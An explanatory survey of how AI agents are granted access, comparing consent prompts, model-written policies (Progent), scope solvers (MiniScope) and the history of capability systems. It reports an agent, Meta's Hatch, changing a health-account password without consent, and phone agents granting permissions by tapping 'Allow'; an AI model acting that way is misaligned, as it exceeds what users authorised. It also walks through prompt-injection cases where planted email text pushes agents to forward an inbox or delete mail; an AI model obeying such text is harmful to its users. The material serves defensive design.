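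Agents that operate the screen themselves pose another difficulty. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines phone agents that answer permission pop-ups to finish their tasks. In one test, an agent is working on a calendar task when a pop-up from the calendar app requests the user's contacts to "share playlists and discover what friends are listening to". If the agent taps "Allow", the phone records a grant that the user never made. A system that accepted only physical input for permission pop-ups would prevent this, but the agent would have to wait for the user.

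Users of consumer agents make one selection, which account to connect, but an account can give an agent very broad access. According to Kumari, in *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, a Meta employee reported in August 2026 that the company's test agent Hatch had accessed Gmail and then changed the password of a health-tracking account without consent. A mailbox receives password-reset links, so access to it can lead to access to many other accounts. Meta has reportedly since added a vault for such links and a "hard gate" that brings back the consent prompt by making Hatch ask before sensitive actions.

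### Four sources of grants

If the user can't select everything, some of the grants have to come from elsewhere. The table compares her selection with three other sources.

| Source of the grants | Who chooses | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's selection | the user | as each need arises | she has to be present, and may select too much |
| A fixed policy | a developer | before anyone uses the agent | one policy has to suit every task |
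| A contract for each task | whoever writes the contract | before the task | somebody has to write one every time |
| A policy written by a model | a language model | when the request arrives, and perhaps later | the model can misjudge what the task needs |

In AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use a fixed policy and let the policy's author decide what each task may do, which sources to trust for protected arguments, and what behaviour should make an agent lose its access. AgentCap checks for conflicting rules, but this can't correct the mistake if the author trusts the wrong source. Shi and colleagues object that no fixed policy suits every task. An agent needs permission to send mail when the user says "email Alice an update", but when the user says "summarize unread emails", that permission only lets an attacker use planted text to send data out.

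Developers also request more permissions than their products use. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compared the functions offered by ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors to other services with the permissions those connectors requested. Six connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 of Gmail's operations when 32 would have been enough. Its permissions included changing and deleting mail, although it advertised only reading.

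A contract for each task, as in PORTICO, can be much narrower. But Santos-Grueiro takes the contract as given and leaves how to produce the best one outside the paper's scope. An office worker won't write a contract before asking an agent to sort some files, so for most people a contract is practical only if software writes it.

### Progent's model-written policies

In Progent, a language model writes the policy, a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The version from May 2026 handles the request about Alice's email as follows:

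1. Before the agent reads anything, the model writes a first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. The policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes rules that allow this. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, finds that the new policy would allow calls that the old one didn't, so the change needs approval.
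3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes to allow posts only to that name. The solver confirms that this only narrows the policy, and the change takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this misleads the model into proposing a rule for sending mail, the solver again finds an expansion that needs approval.

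The model sees no untrusted text when it writes the first policy, but it does when it updates the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warned in March 2026 that text planted in a tool's result could loosen the policy during an update. The solver prevents this from happening silently, unless someone has set Progent to approve every expansion.

The solver can't distinguish a legitimate expansion of access from a malicious one, though. In steps 2 and 4, the model proposes more access because of something in an email, and only the user knows which expansion she wanted. Progent handles the easy questions, but she still has to answer the ones that planted text may have influenced.

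Shi and colleagues tested Progent on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On ASB, another benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent with automatic approval. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model wrote without seeing untrusted text. Automatic approval removes the solver's guarantee, so the 1.0 percent result depends on the model's judgment in writing policies. The zero percent result relied on a reviewer who was presumably paying close attention, unlike a user who has already answered dozens of prompts that day.

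Only 6 percent of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests a light burden but doesn't show how many questions users would get per task. The researchers had also allowed harmless read-only tools for every task, which probably made some policy expansions unnecessary.

CapScope also starts from a prediction of what a task will need. Bouras and colleagues explain that the host turns this prediction into a limit for the whole task before receiving any repository text or tool output. This keeps planted text from influencing the limit, but the prediction can miss a file that only the repository would show to be necessary.

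### MiniScope's solver

MiniScope writes the policy with a solver instead of a model. The agent submits a plan of operations, and the solver works out the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't have yet, either once, for the session or always. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and blocks every call outside the approved scopes.

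The plan is untrusted, and the agent can revise it after reading someone else's text. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, an email about a film night contains an instruction to delete the email after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope requests permission to send and delete messages, and the user refuses. The user has to notice the word "delete" because MiniScope's solver computes the least access needed for any plan it receives, including a malicious one.

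Zhu and colleagues also had language models choose the scopes. Commercial models matched the solver's answer in 70 to 83 percent of cases and open models in 20 to 34 percent. But the solver mainly counts how many operations a scope allows, so a scope with three ways to read a calendar can score as broader than a scope with one way to delete it. Some of the answers that didn't match may therefore have been reasonable.

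A task may have no single smallest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its best answer is unique. One scope might let an agent read every file, while another lets it read and change the files in one folder. Either may be enough for the task, but neither contains the other, so somebody still has to decide whether privacy or protection against damage matters more.

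To estimate the burden on users, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests. The simulated users had to confirm between 18 and 60 percent of them, depending on how cautious they were. A user played by a language model confirmed about a quarter as often as it did when each operation needed its own permission. However, simulated users don't get tired of prompts. The savings also come from broad scopes, and MiniScope doesn't stop an agent from using an approved scope on the wrong message or recipient. Zhu and colleagues chose this design because they expect that people would approve everything without reading if asked about each resource.

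### "Tidy my tax folder and send it to my accountant"

This example, with assumed numbers, shows how much the number of decisions depends on what each one covers. A user keeps 30 tax documents in one folder of an online drive and types the request above. The agent reads the 30 documents, creates four subfolders, moves 28 documents into them and deletes two duplicates. It then looks up the accountant's address in her old mail and sends one message with the documents attached. In total, the agent takes 66 actions, 35 of which change or send something.

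| How the user grants access | Decisions | The most that planted text in a document could do |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt before every action | 66 | whatever she approves without noticing |
| A prompt before changing or sending anything | 35 | read her other files and mail, and whatever she approves without noticing |
| "Always allow" for each of the four tools that change or send something | 4 | change or delete any file, and send anything to anyone |
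| One broad scope each for files and mail | 2 | change or delete any file, and send anything to anyone |
| Selecting the folder and the accountant | 2 | damage the tax folder, or send the accountant something misleading |

In the last row, she picks the folder in a trusted window and the accountant from her contacts. The host then gives the agent a reference to the folder and an object that can send mail only to the accountant. She makes as many decisions as she would when approving two broad scopes, but the agent gets far less access. The host could reduce the possible damage further by letting the agent move files to the bin but not empty it, without asking her anything.

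Two decisions may be too few, however. She selects the folder before she knows what the agent will send, and the folder could contain a medical letter that the accountant shouldn't see. A third decision, in a final prompt listing the attachments, would be worth the interruption because she can't take the message back.

The number of decisions also rises if the agent needs something outside the folder. If a missing bank statement is in her downloads, the agent has to ask for it, and the host opens the file chooser again. With three missing documents she makes six decisions, still far fewer than 35, but the work stops each time until she answers. She could avoid these interruptions by selecting her entire drive at the start, but that would remove most of the protection.

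The later requests are also open to interference from planted text. A document might say that the accountant needs her password file. If the host opens the chooser with that file already selected and she only has to click "OK", the chooser becomes a consent prompt. If it opens with nothing selected, she has to find the file herself, and she may well wonder why the accountant wants it.

### Measuring the burden on users

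*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, finds no agreed criteria for judging whether a system gives agents as little access as possible. It recommends measuring the attacks a system prevents, the legitimate actions it blocks, and the burden it places on users. In the tax example, a design would really reduce the burden if the user spent less time on decisions over the whole task, including setup and later requests, granted no more access than before, and caught at least as many bad requests. Approving two broad scopes takes her less time but grants more access.

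No user study seems to have compared consent prompts with letting users select the objects an AI agent receives. The closest is probably the one in *Options, Not Clicks*, in which 15 of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash to ordinary tool-level prompts. ConLeash offers choices such as searching only the current file or the folder that contains it. But it still interrupts the user when the agent makes a call, and it suggests answers, so the study can't show how well people select from their own files.

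Selection should work best for tasks like the one with the tax folder, where the user can point to nearly everything the agent needs at the start. It will probably help less with coding, where the agent may need a file the developer has never heard of. Researchers could test this by giving people both kinds of task on their own files and having the agent request something unrelated partway through. They would need to record how long people spent on decisions, how much access they granted and how often they refused the unrelated request.

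## Why capability systems stayed rare

A user can hand an agent one particular file or payee only if the underlying software accepts references instead of names. Engineers have been building such systems since about 1970, but most of the systems stayed in laboratories or small markets. If the reasons still apply, capability designs for agents could stay rare too.

### Capability hardware before 1990

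Plessey built the System 250 to control telephone exchanges, and the British Army used it in a battlefield communications network. The exchanges and the network both needed a computer that kept working when part of the software failed. An exchange runs software written specially for it, so Plessey's customers lost little by buying a machine that couldn't run programs written for other computers. Few buyers outside telecommunications could give up that compatibility so easily.

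The University of Cambridge built the CAP computer in the 1970s, and its own researchers were the users. The laboratory later turned to networks of ordinary computers. Virtual memory, which gives each program its own range of addresses, was becoming standard by then. It keeps programs out of each other's memory but doesn't separate the parts of one program, and most designers settled for that level of protection.

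Intel's iAPX 432 processor, released in 1981, protected individual objects in hardware and ran software written in the Ada language. It was several times slower than Intel's 80286, which came out a year later and could run programs written for earlier Intel chips. Capabilities caused only part of the slowness, since Intel had also split the processor across two chips and its compiler produced slow code. Intel dropped the 432 within a few years.

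Small and medium-sized businesses bought IBM's System/38 for its built-in database, and probably few of them knew that it used capabilities. IBM kept the design in the System/38's successor, the AS/400, but soon removed the part that made it a capability system. The System/38's "authorized" pointers carried their own access rights, so changing an object's permissions had no effect on pointers that programs already held. IBM came to see this as a security liability, and the system has since checked the user's permissions separately. A caretaker, an intermediary object that can cut off the access it provides, would have helped only where programs had received their access through one.

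### KeyKOS, EROS and seL4

Tymshare, the company in Hardy's story, developed a capability operating system for IBM mainframes, which a spin-off called Key Logic later sold as KeyKOS. Some customers ran it in production in the 1980s, and it could emulate other operating systems to run their programs. But mainframe owners who mainly wanted to run existing IBM software could do so on an IBM operating system, and KeyKOS found few buyers.

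Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, rebuilt the design for ordinary PCs in the 1990s as EROS. It was faster than Linux at most of the basic operations in his tests, but it had almost no applications and remained a research system.

seL4, from the Australian research centre NICTA, is a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines that controls all access through capabilities. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires. Boeing flew it on an unmanned helicopter in an American military research programme, and it has since found other uses where a failure could kill people. The kernel itself provides no file system and few drivers. Many projects therefore run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, which isolates Linux from the critical parts but leaves ambient authority in place among the programs inside it.

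### Caja, Capsicum and Fuchsia

Google started Caja in 2007 so that a web page could safely include JavaScript from strangers. Caja rewrote that code to reach only the objects the page passed to it. Yahoo used it for small applications on its site, and Google used it in Google Sites and Apps Script, its tool for automating documents. The rewritten code ran more slowly, and some ordinary JavaScript didn't work. Meanwhile, browsers got better at isolating a stranger's code in an iframe, a page within a page, and Apps Script switched to iframes. Google archived Caja in January 2021, after years of little maintenance and several reported vulnerabilities.

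Capsicum has been part of FreeBSD since 2012, and FreeBSD's developers have used it to confine several of the system's own tools. David Drysdale, a Google engineer, ported it to Linux and proposed it to the kernel's developers in 2014, but they never merged it. Linux already had seccomp filters by then.

Google also built a complete capability operating system, Fuchsia, in which a program starts with only the handles that its parent gives it. In 2021 Google began installing it on Nest Hub smart displays already in people's homes, without changing what owners saw on screen. Fuchsia didn't have to support an app store full of older programs on smart displays, but Android has millions of apps, and Fuchsia hasn't replaced it on phones. Google cut the Fuchsia team in its 2023 layoffs.

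### CHERI's first commercial chips

CHERI, a project that the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began around 2010, has brought capabilities back into hardware. On a CHERI processor, a pointer limits which memory a program can reach through it and what the program may do there. A hidden tag marks the pointer as genuine, as on the System/38, and the processor clears the tag if a program tampers with the pointer. A program that tries to read past the end of a list stops with an error instead of exposing the memory beyond it.

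CHERI's capabilities control access to ranges of memory, not to mailboxes or bank accounts. They could stop an attacker from taking over the assistant's software through a memory error, but they wouldn't stop a misled model from paying the wrong account.

Arm built an experimental CHERI processor, Morello, as part of a British programme worth £187 million, according to the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2021). Researchers and companies began receiving Morello boards for testing in 2022. The first commercial chips are much smaller. In April 2025, lowRISC (2025), a non-profit chip designer, announced that SCI Semiconductor's ICENI microcontrollers would reach "first commercial availability this year". The first batch came back from the factory about a year later, according to an SCI co-founder in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026).

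Other firms have since committed to CHERI. Cox (2026), in *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*, reports that the processor designer Codasip is selling part of its business to concentrate on CHERI and other security products. OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project whose current security chip ships in Chromebooks, plans optional CHERI support in the next one. Making it optional lets existing customers keep their already certified software. The CHERI Alliance, an industry group formed in June 2024, lists Google and Siemens among its members.

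The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) finds that adoption is concentrated in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots, and that most organisations still use reprogrammable chips, development boards or early designs. It lists limited commercial demand among the barriers. Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026), by contrast, includes "overwhelming demand" in its headline. The Alliance's account is probably the better guide, because it is less flattering to the Alliance's own technology, while a company that has just raised money has reasons to sound optimistic.

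### How much code has to change

Software written for ambient authority is the most obvious obstacle, and two studies measured how much work it takes to change it. Capsicum's designers compared the code that Google's Chromium browser needed for six sandboxes, each of which confines the part of the browser that displays web pages.

| System and mechanism | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Windows, access-control lists | 22,350 |
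| Linux, seccomp (before filters) | 11,301 |
| Linux, chroot | 605 |
| macOS, Seatbelt | 560 |
| Linux, SELinux | 200 |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 |

Capsicum sandboxed Chromium, a program of 4.3 million lines, with 100 lines of code, fewer than the other methods needed. Its designers argue that it also confined the browser better. They acknowledge that 100 lines were enough only because Google had already divided Chromium into separate processes that exchange messages. Their change to gzip, which had not been divided this way, amounted to about 16 percent of the program.

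"Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX" reports that gzip unexpectedly ran faster in a sandbox because the developers had forgotten to pass the compression level, a global variable, to the new process. The compiler gave no warning, since the variable existed in both processes. Old programs contain many such hidden dependencies, and moving code into a sandbox tends to break them.

The second study, *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021), is by three of CHERI's own developers, Watson, Laurie and Richardson. They recompiled about 6 million lines of desktop software for CHERI, including much of the KDE desktop used on Linux and FreeBSD, and changed 2,071 lines, or 0.034 percent. Excluding changes that only made certain components optional, the total was 1,584 lines, or 0.026 percent, which is about 260 lines per million.

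Desktop applications are easier to port than other software because they seldom manipulate pointers directly. Earlier CHERI ports had changed about 0.1 percent of the code, and porting the FreeBSD kernel required changing 1.4 percent. The researchers spent only three staff-months on the project and ran everything in an emulator with limited testing, so they may have missed faults that would appear in daily use.

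More importantly, the 0.026 percent figure covers only memory safety. The programs already used pointers, and CHERI made them safer without changing which code held them. Dividing a program into compartments that each hold less authority is a separate task, which Watson and colleagues only sketched on a whiteboard. One sketch isolates the image-decoding code. This could be fairly simple because that code takes in compressed data and returns pixels. They warn that adding compartments can be disruptive in software not designed for them.

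Deciding an agent's authority is therefore more like the work on gzip than the work on KDE. Replacing one kind of pointer with another, as in KDE, is mostly mechanical, but deciding which part of a program should hold which reference, as in gzip, requires understanding what the program is for.

### Speed and tools

Poor performance contributed to the failure of the Intel 432 and may have hurt the reputation of capabilities, but it doesn't explain why later capability systems stayed rare. Capsicum adds about 0.06 microseconds to an operation on an open file. Starting a sandboxed gzip takes an extra 2.4 milliseconds, which matters little unless a user compresses thousands of tiny files. Hardware capabilities might even reduce the overhead of sandboxing. Watson and colleagues cite a prediction, from research on prototype chips, that CHERI compartments could exchange messages about 30 times as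 fast as ordinary Unix processes.

Awkward tools have been a longer-lasting problem. Capsicum's designers called programmability the "single largest problem" with their approach, because a programmer who splits a program in two has to write and debug something like a distributed system. Alhindi and Hallett (*Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, 2025) watched developers port software to CHERI and found they struggled with its warnings, error messages and lack of varied documentation. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026), an interim survey for the British government, lists fragmented tools among the five main obstacles to adoption, along with a shortage of chips that can run Linux.

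But poor tools are partly a result of having few users. Linux's tools were also poor at first, and they improved because many people needed them. Something else must have kept capability systems from gaining many users at the start.

### Buyers and rival sandboxes

A buyer can measure a computer's speed before paying for it, but can't easily measure how many attacks it will prevent. Nest Hub owners had no reason to prefer Fuchsia, and IBM's customers wanted a database rather than capabilities. Capability systems succeeded most clearly with buyers who knew exactly how much harm a failure would do them, such as an army or an aircraft maker.

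Cryptocurrency wallets fit the same pattern. A wallet written in JavaScript may include hundreds of packages by outside developers, and in 2018 an attacker used one such package to steal from users of the Copay wallet. Such thefts are immediate and irreversible. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, now uses a tool called LavaMoat to run its packages in Hardened JavaScript compartments and limit what each package can access.

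Most other platform developers found that a sandbox requiring less work was good enough. Linux already had seccomp when Drysdale proposed Capsicum, and Apps Script had iframes when it dropped Caja. Phones give each app its own identity and storage, which removed the worst effects of ambient authority without changing how operating systems check access. In *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, Anderson (2017) argues that users often need finer control, for example to share a single contact. Vendors have added this in places, as with Android's photo picker, without needing a new operating system.

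Existing software and adequate sandboxes explain more of the cases than any other pair of causes. Plessey's exchanges, Boeing's helicopter and the Nest Hub each ran software written or adapted for that one device, while KeyKOS, EROS and Fuchsia on phones had to compete with systems that already ran the software people used. The System/38 is an exception because it sold well but later lost its capabilities for a technical reason.

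### Misunderstandings of the model

Supporters of capability systems have often blamed their rarity on misunderstandings, and *Capability Myths Demolished* is the main statement of this view. In it, Miller and colleagues dispute three claims: that capabilities are equivalent to access-control lists, that nobody can revoke them, and that capability systems can't stop authority from spreading. They trace the third claim, the "Confinement Myth", to a 1984 argument by Boebert about a system with two levels of secrecy.

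Alice works at the lower level and Bob at the higher one. Bob may read files at both levels but write only at the higher one, so that he can't leak secrets. Alice may write to a lower-level file called Low. Boebert's attack goes like this:

1. Alice stores her capability to write to Low inside Low itself.
2. Bob reads Low, as he is allowed to, and obtains the capability.
3. Bob uses it to copy a secret into Low, where Alice can read it.

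The attack works if programs can store and read capabilities like any other data. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems keep the two apart, so permission to read data from Low doesn't include permission to take capabilities out of it, and Bob gets nothing he can use. KeyKOS had confined programs in practice, and one of the critics, Karger, acknowledged this in 1988. Later papers, including an influential one on Java security, still repeated the objection.

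Boebert's argument about confinement applies to systems where a capability is only a string of bits, unless their designers add further protection. This includes AI agents with bearer tokens in their context, because the model can write a token anywhere it can write text.

The word "capability" also causes confusion. Linux uses "capabilities" to mean a fixed set of broad privileges, such as the power to change the owner of any file on the system. A programmer who knows only these could reasonably conclude that capabilities give only coarse control over access.

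Miller and colleagues give good evidence that experts held these beliefs. They quote several papers, and the security researcher David Wagner let them record that he had once considered access control lists and capabilities roughly equivalent. It is harder to show that the beliefs kept anybody from buying or building a system. Boebert published after Intel had released the 432, so his paper can't have caused its failure. IBM removed its authorized pointers because they really could not be revoked.

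Persuasion has also been slow for other reasons. The USENIX Security conference rejected *Capability Myths Demolished* in 2003, and Miller (2003) invited colleagues to discuss "our failure to convince" in *Notice of New Thread*. Jerry Leichter praised the paper by Miller and colleagues in a 2015 mailing-list exchange, but thought it "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the model and new implementations. This is a fair complaint for someone choosing a product, because a forwarder in a research system doesn't help if the product on sale lacks one.

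Morningstar, in Habitat Chronicles, explains the resistance more simply. Most people expect an access check to begin by establishing who is making the request, and capability systems skip that step. He adds that people dislike being told they are doing everything wrong, and that many see the freedom to delegate as a loss of control.

### Where the idea spread without the name

Parts of the idea have become common in systems that nobody calls capability systems. Unix file descriptors are one example. Linux rejected Capsicum, but in 2020 it added a system call, openat2, that can confine a path to one folder. The developer of openat2 acknowledged that the feature descended from Drysdale's work on Capsicum.

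Unguessable links are probably the form of capability that most people have used. Someone who shares a document with "anyone with the link" doesn't have to find out whether the recipient has an account. People accept the risk of leaks because sharing this way is easy.

File choosers, photo pickers and wallet compartments also belong on the list. In each case, developers added a reference at a point in an existing system where it solved an immediate problem, and left the rest unchanged. Users did not have to replace their operating system or give up their programs.

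### Whether agents will be different

Agents improve the prospects for capabilities. Their tool interfaces are only a few years old, so there is less to rewrite, and MCP's maintainers have shown they will make changes that break existing software. Speed is no longer an objection, because a model takes seconds to choose its next step, while a lookup in a private table takes microseconds.

Developers can also put a capability in front of an old service without changing the service. In the invoice example, the firm could write a small adapter that holds the owner's bank session and gives the assistant only the payer object from earlier. The bank would still receive ordinary requests. KeyKOS customers had to move to a new operating system, whereas a firm can start with one adapter for payments and leave its other tools alone.

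Language models can write much of this code. The models in the TACIT tests used typed Scala about as well as ordinary tool calls, and CHERI's compiler can now flag many of the lines that need changing. LavaMoat drafts its limits without a model, by scanning what each package uses. If work like the CHERI desktop port took days instead of months, adapting old software would be much less of an obstacle.

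AI may also raise demand for memory-safe hardware. Davis (2026), in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, describes a flaw that a language model found and that CHERI would have made much less dangerous. OpenTitan cites AI-discovered vulnerabilities as a reason for adding CHERI. Both have an interest in CHERI's success. The demand would also be for memory protection, which doesn't by itself limit what an agent may do.

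The argument against capabilities is that people want agents for the tasks that capabilities handle badly. A coding agent is useful because it can run the compilers, package managers and scripts that a developer already has. An agent that clicks through an accounting program is useful because the program has no interface other than the screen. The agent works inside the owner's logged-in session and can click anything she can. An adapter is of little use there unless somebody first builds a programming interface for the program.

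Broad access is also a selling point. An assistant that can search every folder for a missing bank statement is more helpful than one that stops to ask for it, and many Claude Code users allow any Python command for convenience. Companies competing to offer the most helpful agent have little reason to ship one with narrower access unless customers have already been harmed or a regulator requires it.

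Having models write the adapters doesn't remove the hardest part of the work either, which is deciding what the payer should allow. A model can get that wrong, and because the adapter holds the whole bank session, a mistake exposes everything that session can reach. So a person should review each adapter, which is feasible for a dozen lines of code that move money but not for adapters covering every command a coding agent might run.

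Past experience suggests that capabilities will be adopted first for actions like payments and outgoing mail, which involve few operations and where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse. Wallet makers adopted them under similar conditions. For general coding and screen use, a sandbox with an automated reviewer will probably be good enough for most buyers, much as seccomp was on Linux.

The advantage of new interfaces may not last. MCP's rules already rely on OAuth tokens and the user's identity, even for handles. Developers are now building servers and company login systems around those rules, adding to the software a later capability design would have to work with.
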